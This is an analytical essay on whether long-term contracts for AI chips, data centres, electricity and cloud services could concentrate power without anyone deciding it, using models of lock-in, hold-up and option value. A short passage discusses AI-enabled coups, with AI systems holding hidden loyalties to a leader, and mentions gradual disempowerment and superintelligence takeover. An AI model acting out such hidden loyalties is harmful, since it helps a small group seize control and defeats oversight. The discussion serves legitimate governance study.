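# AI Infrastructure and the Concentration of Power: Can Accumulated Commitments Close Future Options?

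## What does it mean for AI infrastructure to concentrate power without a single decision?

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, electricity supply, cloud services (computing power rented over the internet) and finished platforms that companies and governments use to build and run AI systems. Much of it is expensive to build and takes years to pay for itself, so its builders want long-term contracts from customers. A developer signs for computing capacity years ahead, a utility builds a power station largely for one data centre, and a ministry moves its records onto one supplier's platform. Each of these is a commitment, meaning a contract, investment, approval or practice that makes it harder to change course later.

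Some researchers worry that such commitments could together leave a few companies or governments in control of AI, even if each commitment makes sense to the people who sign it. Everyone else could be left with few options, meaning courses of action they could still take without losing more than they could bear. This could happen without any board, parliament or regulator ever voting for it.

### The layers and who holds them

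*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) defines infrastructure as whatever turns financial investment into working AI capacity, including telecommunications, data and skilled technical labour as well as hardware. Five layers are enough to trace the commitments. The table shows the usual arrangement in each, though there are many exceptions.

| Layer | Who owns or supplies it | Who finances it | Who hosts it | Who uses it |
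|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia; manufacturers such as TSMC | Shareholders, and customers who order ahead | Data-centre operators | Cloud companies and AI developers |
| Data centres | Large cloud companies and specialist landlords | The owners' profits, banks, bond buyers, private funds | Towns and counties that grant land and permits | AI developers and other businesses |
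| Electricity supply | Utilities and independent power producers | Investors, whom customers repay through their bills | Regional grids and the communities along them | Data centres, alongside homes and factories |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Mostly the cloud companies themselves | Their own or leased data centres | AI developers, firms, governments |
| Deployed platforms | AI developers and software firms such as Palantir | Venture capital, subscriptions, public budgets | Cloud companies | Agencies, businesses, the public |

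Several companies belong in more than one row. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out computing and trains its own models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how a company in this position can also build its models into office software, distribute them through an operating system and collect usage data that improves the next product. Customers get a service whose parts work together, but find it harder to leave once they have adapted their data, security procedures and staff skills to it. The same work points out that rival models may all depend on one cloud provider or one chip supplier. Counting the AI products on sale can therefore make the industry look less concentrated than it is.

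Sources differ on how concentrated this dependence is. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes a claim from 2023 that, with very few exceptions, every start-up and AI laboratory relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google to train its systems and reach customers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a longer list: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Tesla, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, then Oracle, Palantir and a few others, with banks, venture capital, research organisations and government agencies behind them. Neither list measures the dependence, but the difference matters because a dozen competing companies would give customers more choice than three would.

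The cost of training limits how many companies can enter the field. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. A company that wants to become a frontier developer (one that trains the most capable models, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do) must raise that money or find a partner that already owns the computing hardware.

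### Power, path dependence and lock-in

In this argument, power is the ability to set terms others must accept. It depends heavily on exit cost, which is everything a party loses by leaving an arrangement, including payments it still owes, assets it must write off and any interruption of service.

Suppose a hospital group pays $10 million a year for an AI service. A rival offers the same service for $8 million a year, but moving the records and retraining the staff would cost $5 million. If the group plans two years ahead, switching would save $4 million and cost $5 million, so the group stays. The supplier can keep charging $10 million, or even slightly more. At $11 million a year, switching would save $6 million over two years, and the group would leave. The cost of switching sets the limit of the supplier's power over this customer.

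Besides setting the price, a supplier of scarce computing can decide whose orders to fill first and which uses to allow. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* calls this structural power: whoever controls computing resources affects who can develop advanced models, who can deploy them at scale and who ends up as a "rule-taker". Customers can also have power over suppliers, since a data-centre owner with one very large tenant is vulnerable if that tenant leaves.

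Path dependence means that earlier choices affect how difficult or likely later ones are. Lock-in is the strong form, in which the actors are unable or unwilling to bear the burden of changing course. Jedlička uses the standard example of railways. The United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War. The Union's victory sped the spread of one gauge, and as more track and rolling stock fitted it, any other became a worse choice for the next railway.

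The management scholars Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) argue in *Organizational Path Dependence* that people use "path dependence" too loosely. If it means only that history matters, then every decision is path-dependent and the idea explains nothing. They reserve the term for a process with three phases. At first an organisation has a wide choice, though its habits and rules already narrow it somewhat. Then some event sets off a self-reinforcing process, in which each repetition of a choice makes the same choice more attractive next time. In the last phase, lock-in, the organisation keeps reproducing the pattern even when better alternatives exist. They treat lock-in as a matter of degree that leaves people some room to move, but they do not count a process without it as path-dependent. That seems too strict for the study of contracts, since a contract can make leaving ten per cent more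 expensive without trapping anybody, but their demand for a self-reinforcing process is useful.

The definition of lock-in includes the words "can or will" because people may be able to reverse a commitment but not want to. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present events could shape the very long run, notes that a definition based on the impossibility of escape misses powerful people who could change course but do not want to. For example, a cloud company may be able to release its dependent customers but choose not to because it profits from their dependence. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society becomes locked in when great uncertainty about how it will turn out gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. It concedes that this definition draws no sharp line between lock-in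 and ordinary path dependence. The essay is also concerned with effects that last for a good part of civilisation's future, and a fifteen-year electricity contract is very short on that scale. Anyone who says that infrastructure deals "lock in" a result therefore has to specify for whom and for how long.

### The argument in five premises

The argument has five steps, and each could turn out to be false.

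1. **Commitments accumulate.** Companies and governments enter new long-term commitments faster than old ones expire or end early.
2. **Each commitment raises exit costs.** At least one party finds it dearer to change course than it did before signing.
3. **Commitments reinforce one another.** One commitment makes the next more likely, or makes the others harder to leave.
4. **The remaining choices favour a few actors.** As options disappear, a small number of companies or governments gain the ability to set terms for the rest.
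5. **Nobody decided on the whole.** People chose the parts, but no person or body chose the combined result.

The first premise depends on how long data-centre contracts run and who owes what if they end, so evidence of construction is not enough to support it. Schön and colleagues report a McKinsey projection that worldwide data-centre demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030. That would be a huge expansion, but tenants who rent capacity by the month are committed to very little.

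A common mistake about the second is to count money already spent. That money is gone whatever the company does next, and Sydow and colleagues point out that, on the textbook view of rational choice, it should not affect later decisions. If a company leaves a data centre that cost a billion dollars to build, it loses only what the building could still have earned in its present use, minus what it would earn in another.

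They also supply a test for the third premise. Reinforcement requires switching to become harder as commitments accumulate. Two assets may fit each other so well that replacing either is awkward, but if the difficulty stays the same for decades, switching is, in their words, "difficult but not increasingly impossible".

The other three premises can hold while the fourth fails, as with the QWERTY keyboard layout. Sydow and colleagues treat the layout, which has dominated for more than a century, as a leading case of lock-in. Manufacturers made QWERTY keyboards because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Yet no keyboard company can use this lock-in to dictate terms, because anyone may make a QWERTY keyboard. Contracts can also restrain the stronger side. When a customer agrees to a fixed price for ten years, the customer gives up some freedom to leave, but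 the supplier gives up the freedom to raise the price. Whether lock-in concentrates power depends on who owns the thing that others cannot leave, and on whether that owner may change the terms.

Schön and colleagues list the concentration of power among the conditions that give rise to path dependence, whereas in the fourth premise it is a result. Both may be true, in which case they form a feedback loop. But the dominance of a few firms in AI is weak evidence for the premise, because the same firms were large before they signed most of these deals. Better evidence would show that their customers, rivals or regulators had fewer workable alternatives after the commitments than before.

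History offers cases on both sides of the fifth premise. Parliament settled Britain's dispute over railway gauges with the Gauge Act of 1846, so lock-in can follow from a decision. Sydow and colleagues recount that the VHS video format won partly because of strategy, as Matsushita secured films for it in an agreement with the major Hollywood studios. They nonetheless define path dependence by its unintended consequences, since even a deliberate first move can have results that the people who made it did not foresee. The premise can therefore hold even if a company wants to dominate its own market, as long as nobody chose the combined effect of its contracts, its rivals' contracts and the public's investment in the grid. If a few executives or officials did foresee that effect and work towards it, the premise would be false, but power would be just as concentrated.

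### Where the argument comes from

The closest existing idea is gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over society without any takeover. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers, whose pay has been around 60 per cent of US output for over a century. If AI does the work instead, governments and firms have less reason to serve people, much as governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens. Competition drives the change because firms that keep humans in charge lose ground to firms that do not. The effects also spread from one domain to another, as when companies use economic power to shape policy in ways that bring them more of it.

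The infrastructure argument uses this picture of slow, mutually reinforcing erosion but reaches a different conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear that influence will pass from humans to AI systems, which they distinguish from the more familiar worry that a small group of humans will hold too much. Infrastructure commitments mainly raise the familiar worry. They could also take effect sooner, because a cloud contract can narrow a government's choices even if AI never replaces most workers.

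The idea of accumulation has a second source in philosophy. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates two hypotheses about how AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as the actions of an uncontrollable superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event brings an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulation of harms, including manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks, whereas the infrastructure argument concerns an accumulation of obligations and doesn't require a collapse. Alternatives may disappear even while the data centres run well and the customers are satisfied. Her point about method still applies, because an assessor who examines each step separately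 and finds each one tolerable can miss the danger in the total.

Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people resist by organising, striking and voting, and that a forecast without conflict is a poor one. He cites the Hollywood writers who bargained for rules on AI in 2023. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and push back. They answer that the remedy may move the problem elsewhere, because citizens become more dependent on the state if it shares out the wealth from AI. Still, the objection has force against the third premise. A fair account of how commitments support each other must also include what undoes them, such as local opposition or a cheaper offer from a rival. Jedlička's own historical examples give only modest grounds for confidence in resistance. He grants that the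 machine-breaking revolts of the early nineteenth century often had short-lived direct effects, and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

A deliberate seizure of power is a different danger from a gradual accumulation of commitments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to take control of a country. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but AI systems loyal to one leader could do their work. Investigators can try to catch the conspirators in such a coup, and auditors can check the software for hidden loyalties. Ordinary contracts can concentrate power without any conspiracy, so the remedies have to lie in the contracts and the rules around them.

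The two dangers are connected in one way. If a few organisations already hold most of the computing capacity, a group that wants to seize power has fewer places to capture. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) count takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among their main concerns. They therefore propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

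### How hard to reverse?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, makes the boldest version of the argument. It claims that concentration of power through AI infrastructure will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established", because computing costs have left only a handful of companies able to train leading models, and because better models attract more users, who generate more data for improving the models. This explains how a leader could pull ahead, but it does not show that nobody could later break up the leader, regulate it or buy from someone else. The passage also doesn't estimate what any of those would cost.

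MacAskill and Moorhouse speak more cautiously of "hard-to-reverse" concentration. An even weaker claim is that each commitment only makes reversal more expensive. The strongest and weakest claims need different evidence. If companies or governments reversed a few large commitments at an affordable cost, that would be strong evidence against the strong claim but almost none against the weak one. But the weak claim may be trivial because, as Sydow and colleagues noted, almost any investment makes some later choice more expensive.

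The version worth testing, which lies in between, is that the cost of leaving will outgrow what those who want to leave can pay, while those who could afford to change the arrangement prefer to keep it. This may be true for some customers and not others. For example, a national government might buy its way out of a platform contract at a price that would bankrupt a town.

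## How can separate, reasonable choices remove later options?

The cost of leaving an arrangement can outgrow what people can pay only if something keeps raising it. Economists and political scientists have identified several ways this can happen while everyone involved chooses sensibly. Most of their examples concern typewriters, trains and land, and each mechanism requires certain conditions that AI infrastructure may or may not meet.

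### An accident of timing

W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford University, devised the best-known model of the process. Economists usually cite his 1989 version, but *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) already contained the essentials.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers choose one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each takes whichever technology offers them more at that moment. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each purchase also makes the chosen technology better for the next buyer, because use exposes faults and suggests improvements. Economists call this increasing returns.

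Say that x people have already bought A and y have bought B, and that each earlier buyer adds a gain of g. A buyer who prefers B by an amount p gets gx from choosing A and p + gy from choosing B. She therefore takes A, against her own taste, when

x − y > p / g

The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the strength of her preference for B divided by the gain per adopter. If her preference is 6 and the gain is 2, the threshold is a lead of 3. At exactly 3, she finds A and B equally good and presumably follows her taste and takes B. At 4, A's lead is worth 8 to her and her preference for B only 6, so she takes A.

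After that, nobody buys B again. Buyers who prefer A keep choosing it, and those who prefer B now choose A too, so its lead grows. Before that point, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Arthur calls the two points of no return absorbing barriers. If buyers who prefer A have tastes as strong as those who prefer B, the barriers stand at four ahead and four behind, and the market reaches one of them after sixteen buyers on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but once A is two buyers ahead, its chance rises to three in four.

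The order in which buyers arrive determines which technology wins. Suppose four of eight buyers prefer technology A and the other four prefer technology B. If the four who prefer one technology arrive first, all eight buy it. If the two groups alternate, each technology sells four and either could still win. An observer who knew every buyer's tastes and payoffs, but not the order of arrival, could predict that one technology would eventually take the market, but not which one.

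In the model, exit costs also grow with A's lead. Just after A gains its four-buyer lead, a subsidy slightly above 2 would bring the next B-preferring buyer back to B. Once the lead reaches twenty, the subsidy must exceed 34. Arthur concludes that a government that prefers one technology should act early. He also warns that trying to keep two such technologies in balance puts policy on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy does nothing for the lagging technology and a large one drives out the leader.

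This is the kind of self-reinforcing process that the third premise requires, but it does not operate everywhere. In Arthur's example, hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as its use grows because the good dam sites run out. Later buyers then turn to other sources, and he expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market for similar reasons. AI infrastructure probably contains both patterns. Engineers who know how to program one company's chips make those chips more attractive to the next employer, whereas each data centre on a crowded grid can make the next connection slower and more expensive. Increasing returns may also run out, and Arthur allows that two technologies can then coexist.

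Two of his assumptions fit AI infrastructure badly. He assumes that buyers cannot wait because their old machines have stopped working, but a company can often postpone a data centre. He also assumes that nobody owns either technology or sets its price, but Nvidia owns its chip designs.

### The keyboard that nobody designed as a system

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) supplied the theory's standard historical case. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. QWERTY's early lead was very small, with perhaps 5,000 of these typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs had no typebars, so they didn't need QWERTY. Some used a layout called the "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between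 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

David, an economic historian, traces the change to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's layout. He identifies three conditions that turned a small lead into lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was worth little to an office without a typist who knew its keys.
- **Economies of scale.** As more people learned QWERTY, an office could find a trained typist more easily, and a typist could find more machines to work on.
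- **Investment that is hard to reverse.** Typists could not cheaply unlearn a layout.

Typewriter makers, however, could cheaply rearrange their keys, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Lock-in to AI platforms may likewise be milder than it looks, because a newcomer could copy the interface that customers already know and let them change supplier without retraining everybody. The newcomer would need the legal right to copy the interface, as typewriter makers evidently had with the keyboard layout.

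Manufacturers, employers, typists and typing schools formed a system that David called "nobody's design". In this small-scale example of the fifth premise, each had a good reason for what it did. An employer, for example, had little reason to retrain its typists on a better layout because they could take the new skill to another firm.

David's further claim, that the market settled on the wrong keyboard, is less secure. He relies partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), call the QWERTY case "highly problematic", citing their own earlier study of it. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to check reported myths about the layout's origins and evolution,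 and found strong support for David's arguments, though a correct account of QWERTY's origins would not prove that another layout was better.

Nuclear reactors resemble data centres more closely. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) explains why light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, dominate the market, although he reports that they are considered inferior to other designs. The US Navy adopted them early for submarines and paid for heavy development, so they had a long head start when a civilian market appeared. The Navy was a single government customer with its own purpose, and it did not need to intend any effect on civilian power. An early defence contract for an AI system could conceivably have a similar effect.

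### How Ithaca lost its train

Options can also disappear without increasing returns. In the 1950s, a passenger train was the only transport to Ithaca, New York, that worked in all weather. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the railway did not earn enough and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had avoided the train. In 1966 Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, called this the "tyranny of small decisions".

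Kahn proposed asking every resident how much they would pledge each year to keep the service available. Suppose 10,000 residents would each give $5 a year to have the train as a fallback, and the railway loses $30,000 a year. Together, the residents value the line at $50,000 a year beyond what they spend on tickets, so keeping it would be worthwhile. But the railway charges only for journeys, not for being available in a snowstorm. No single traveller could have saved the line by taking the train more often.

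The mechanism depends on a large fixed cost. A railway that keeps only a tenth of its passengers, for example, must still maintain the whole line. A second supplier of computing might be in this position if many customers want it as a fallback but buy from the market leader, each assuming that the alternative will still be there next year. Checking whether this is happening requires data on the smaller supplier's costs and sales. If its sales are growing, it is not in this danger.

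The fifth premise also needs more careful wording in light of the Ithaca case. The railway's managers decided to close the line because of its revenue, so "nobody decided" is too strong for such a case. It's more accurate to say that the people who bore the loss were never asked to make the larger decision, which for the travellers was whether to keep the train. Kahn argues that a hundred people who each choose something would not necessarily have voted for the combined result of their choices.

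Sometimes no one makes a final decision. In 1982 the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts, almost half of which disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Landowners and developers converted hundreds of small tracts one by one, and no one addressed the future of the marshes as a whole. A series of local permits for data centres resembles the marsh case more than the railway case, because each council considers only its own site.

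### Why politics may be harder to reverse

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, extends these ideas from markets to government. Like Sydow and colleagues, he uses "path dependence" in the narrow sense of a self-reinforcing process. He borrows the political scientist Margaret Levi's comparison of this process to climbing a tree. A climber can turn back or climb across to another branch, but she tends to follow the one she started on.

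He illustrates the logic with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, adding one more hardly changes the proportions. Early draws thus settle the mixture, which can end up at any proportion, whereas Arthur's model ends with a single winner. A market for AI services could likewise settle into a stable division among three or four suppliers. Later customers could choose among them but would have little influence over what they offered.

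Pierson gives four reasons why such processes should be especially common in politics. Political action is mostly collective, so people have to coordinate. Politics has many formal institutions that resist change. People who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage over others. And politics is so complex and opaque that people struggle to tell what caused a result, or whether another choice would have worked better.

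A citizen who dislikes a tax authority's AI platform must persuade enough other people to make it a political issue, whereas a shop can replace its accounting software without asking anyone. The authority may also have written the platform into its regulations, and officials who depend on it may help draft the requirements for its successor. If the service is poor, the public may be unable to tell whether the software, the budget or the law is to blame.

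People also invest in whatever the rules reward. Pierson's later book, quoted in Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008), uses the economist Douglass North's example that where institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. David's *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) compares an organisation's channels and codes for passing information to durable machinery. An agency that rearranges its forms, job descriptions and reporting lines around one platform would have to scrap those arrangements if it left, even though they don't appear on its balance sheet.

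Public rules and private equipment can also make each other harder to change. Unruh (2000) argues in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that industrial economies stayed with fossil fuels because their technologies and governing institutions developed together. On this view, a cheaper alternative may not spread on its merits alone, because the rules and organisations around the old technology would also have to change.

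Pierson gives plausible reasons why political decisions are harder to reverse, but does not measure how much harder. Political authority can also make change easier, because a legislature can impose on everyone at once a change that no buyer could achieve alone, as Parliament did with railway gauges. The institutions that make a policy hard to repeal can protect a limit on powerful companies as well as a contract that favours them.

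### Why not wait?

If early choices have such lasting effects, a careful company or government might prefer to delay. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the economic case for delay in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which is about the development of wild land. Nobody can restore a wilderness once a developer has destroyed it, but if the developer waits, people may learn what the land is worth and can still build later. Waiting therefore has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits omits. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

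The same reasoning applies to a company with a site for a data centre. If demand for computing holds up, the project will gain $60 million. If demand collapses, it will lose $40 million. The company thinks these equally likely, so building now is worth $10 million on average. Suppose that a year's delay would cost $8 million but would reveal which case is true. The company would then build only on good news:

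- **Build now:** ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10
- **Wait, then decide:** ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 − 8 = 22

Building now looks profitable, yet waiting is worth more than twice as much.

Economists define the value of the option in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they relate. Investment theorists, following Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, count the net advantage of postponing, which here is $12 million. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is what the information is worth once the company has left the site empty. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the company could expect $30 million with the information and $10 million without it, so the quasi-option value is $20 million. This amount is also the most that the company should pay to wait.

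According to guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, this value depends on uncertainty, a commitment that is hard to reverse, and an opportunity to learn. In the example, if the company could sell the building and equipment for enough that a collapse in demand cost it only $10 million, building at once would be worth $25 million, more than waiting. And if the company could discover the demand only by building, it would learn nothing from waiting a year unless a competitor built in the meantime.

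Now suppose that two companies want the site, so neither can be certain it will remain available. If both try to build now, or both wait until next year, a coin toss decides who gets it. If only one tries to build now, it takes the site and the other gets nothing. The table gives one company's average gain in millions of dollars.

| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds now | 5 | 10 |
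| Company waits | 0 | 11 |

If each company could be sure that the other would wait, both would wait, because each could then expect $11 million instead of $10 million. But it is hard to be sure. Once a company sees more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will build now, it does better to build now itself. The rival can make the same calculation, so each company's suspicion gives the other a good reason to hurry. If both build now, they can expect $10 million between them instead of the $22 million they could have expected by waiting, and half the time the winner will own a data centre that nobody needs.

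Neither company reasoned badly or wanted this result. A binding promise to wait would solve the problem if the companies could agree on one and the law allowed it. The race also depends on scarcity. If a dozen similar sites are available, losing one matters little, and the companies again have reason to wait. The pressure to commit early should be strongest for scarce resources, such as a place in a queue for a grid connection or an early delivery of chips.

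### When is lock-in a failure?

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices constrain present ones, but they object to the conclusion that markets have therefore failed. They distinguish first-, second- and third-degree path dependence, which other writers often conflate.

In the mildest case, an early choice is hard to reverse but does no harm. Someone who parts his hair on the left one morning may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In the second case, a choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third and most serious case, people made, or are still making, an avoidable mistake, because a better course was known and feasible and they did not take it. On this account, only the third case is a real inefficiency. The first two are to be expected in any world with durable goods and imperfect knowledge.

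This test, which they call remediability, is demanding because it counts the cost of the remedy. Suppose that moving every office to a better keyboard would bring benefits of $1 billion but organising the move would cost $1.2 billion. By their standard, the old keyboard is then the efficient choice. They treat coordination as a real cost, like the cost of steel, so showing that people would do better if coordination were free does not show that the old keyboard is inefficient.

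Liebowitz and Margolis apply the test to an example from Arthur's 1989 article. The first buyer chooses technology A because it gives him a payoff of 10, while B would give him 4. Later buyers also choose A, although B would serve them all better if enough people adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if buyers can see that B will be better for a large group, and that the group will be large, each can expect the others to choose B and do the same. If nobody knows this, the mistake was unavoidable. The failure is remediable only if somebody knows that B is better but finds no way to profit from that knowledge.

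They argue that the owner of the better technology can usually pay early users to join and recover the money from later ones. They recast Arthur's figures as a contest between two towns for 100 firms, where a single landowner owns each town and each firm benefits from the firms already there. The landowner in the better town could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting tenants, compared with 1,450 for the landowner in the worse town, and so could win even after a slow start.

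The history of video recorders supports Liebowitz and Margolis. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a summary of the theory, lists VHS as an inferior technology that locked in. But by their account, Sony's Betamax had the American market for home recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette, which held more tape, and in 1977 the electronics company RCA launched a VHS machine that recorded for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the other technical differences fairly trivial. Sydow and colleagues give more weight to a deal with the film studios, but on either account a format with a long head start lost to one that offered buyers something they wanted.

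Proven cases of avoidable, inefficient lock-in seem to be rare. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for them in a laboratory market in 2009 and found none. They concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Participants in the laboratory did not have to pay off investments such as power stations, but the theory's founders were also cautious. David called it an open empirical question how much of the world works like QWERTY, and Arthur wrote that his results still needed empirical proof.

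Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior options in private markets, but they added that less is known about other settings. This exception is large here because utilities, defence ministries and public agencies make many of the commitments in question. Cowan's reactors, which began as a naval project, may be an example, but his evidence would still have to show that someone at the time knew of a better, affordable alternative.

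### Lost choice without waste

The infrastructure argument depends on people losing options and others gaining power over them. Both can happen without any waste, so efficiency matters less to the argument than it first appears.

When Arthur's eight buyers arrive in alternating order and split evenly between the technologies, their payoffs add up to 72. When the four who prefer A come first and all eight take A, the payoffs add up to 80, because the later buyers benefit from more accumulated experience. Lock-in is therefore the more efficient result. But the next buyer who prefers B would then get 16 from A and only 6 from B. If one company owned A and could set its price, it could charge her almost 10 and she would still buy. After an even split, she would get 14 from B and only 8 from A, so she would choose B even if A were free. Because the charge only moves money from the buyer to the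 owner, an economist who adds up the total gains will find no inefficiency.

The market remedy in Liebowitz and Margolis's example can itself concentrate power. A landowner who pays the first firms to come and charges the later ones may well lead everyone to the better town, but everyone then rents from that landowner. Private ownership prevents the inefficient result by giving one party control of the place that the others need.

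Their critique nevertheless limits the argument, because people can sometimes bargain over lock-in before it happens. The early tenants in their example can get long leases at low rents because the landowner needs them. A cloud customer that foresees its dependence may similarly insist on a lower price or a guaranteed right to leave. If it gives up that right for a discount, it has sold an option at a price it found acceptable, and its later regret is weak evidence of injustice. The complaint is stronger from those who never had a chance to bargain, such as a company that enters the market later, a household on the same electricity grid, or the next elected government.

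## How do commitments between several parties hold each other in place?

A customer that negotiates protection in advance still has to trust its supplier to keep the agreement, and the supplier has to trust the customer. Trust is hardest when one side must first build something that nobody else would want.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a power line and substation for one data centre, whose owner has agreed to pay $120 million to use them. Without that customer, the equipment would fetch only $30 million. Once it is built, the owner can offer $40 million instead. The utility would lose $60 million by accepting, but $70 million if the owner left. Economists call this the hold-up problem. They call the equipment a relationship-specific asset because it is worth much more within this relationship than outside it.

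When a company sinks money into a project with a partner, the partner can use that sunk cost to demand better terms, a risk the company would not face if it invested alone. A utility that expects a data centre's owner to make such a demand may refuse to build, even though both would have profited. The owner is also at risk. If regulators did not limit electricity prices, the owner of a billion-dollar data centre with a single grid connection might have to pay almost anything the utility asked.

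### Hostages

Medieval rulers sometimes sealed a treaty by sending a son to live at the other ruler's court as a hostage. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applies the idea to business. Trading partners whose dealings rest on specialised, irreversible investments can protect the relationship if each puts up a "hostage", an asset it will lose if it breaks its word.

In the example, the owner could give the utility a $90 million deposit, which the owner would forfeit by breaking the agreement. Offering $40 million instead of $120 million would then save the owner $80 million but lose it the $90 million deposit. The deposit would also compensate the utility if the owner left anyway, and an owner willing to pay it probably expects to stay. But the utility might look for an excuse to keep the deposit, so the owner will want a commitment in return, such as a large penalty that the utility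 must pay if the power arrives late.

Both sides have deliberately raised their exit costs. Without those costs, the power line might not have been built. In AI infrastructure, a minimum-spend contract, under which the buyer owes a fixed sum whether or not it uses the capacity, can serve as a hostage, as can the shares that some chip makers and cloud companies buy in their own customers.

Williamson contrasts these credible commitments with credible threats, in which one side invests alone to get ahead of a rival. Both usually involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse, so an outsider may struggle to tell them apart. A developer that reserves computing capacity years ahead may be reassuring its supplier, keeping the capacity from competitors, or both.

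### Why nobody leaves first

Suppose an AI developer, the cloud company that runs its models and the utility that powers the data centre have each found a better use for their money or equipment elsewhere. A party that leaves while either of the others stays loses 10, mostly in penalties. If all three leave together, they cancel the penalties and each gains 5. For simplicity, a party that stays breaks even, because the penalties compensate it for any partners it loses.

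| What the other two do | Result if this party stays | Result if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0 | −10 |
| One stays, one leaves | 0 | −10 |
| Both leave | 0 | +5 |

If everyone is staying, a party that leaves alone drops from 0 to −10, and if everyone is leaving, one that decides to stay drops from 5 to 0. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning no party can do better by changing only its own choice. All three parties prefer to leave together, but they may never do so.

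Call p the chance that both of the others will leave. Leaving is worthwhile only if

5p − 10(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 2/3

Suppose the developer is 80 per cent sure that the cloud company will leave and, independently, 80 per cent sure that the utility will. The chance that both will leave is then 64 per cent, which is slightly too low, so the developer stays. If the other two have the same doubts, all three stay, even though each would gladly leave with the others. A party with two partners must be about 82 per cent sure of each before it leaves, and a party with ten must be about 96 per cent sure of each. Adding parties can therefore make an arrangement harder to leave even if no penalty rises, which is one way the third premise could hold.

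The trap depends on each party's uncertainty about the others. If the three knew one another's figures and could see one another move, the first departure would lead to the other two. The third party would gain by following the others, and the second, knowing this, could safely follow the first. The three could also sign an agreement to leave that took effect only if all of them signed. Signing would carry no risk, but one party could still hold out for a bigger share. The utility, for example, might demand 4 from each of the others, who would still gain 1 each.

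An outside observer cannot easily tell a group that is trapped in its contracts from one that prefers to keep them, because the members stay in both cases. If leaving together would make each of the three parties worse off by 1, all three would stay, and they would be right to do so. Anyone who claims that a real group of companies cannot escape its contracts must therefore show that its members would gain by leaving together.

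### Carbon lock-in

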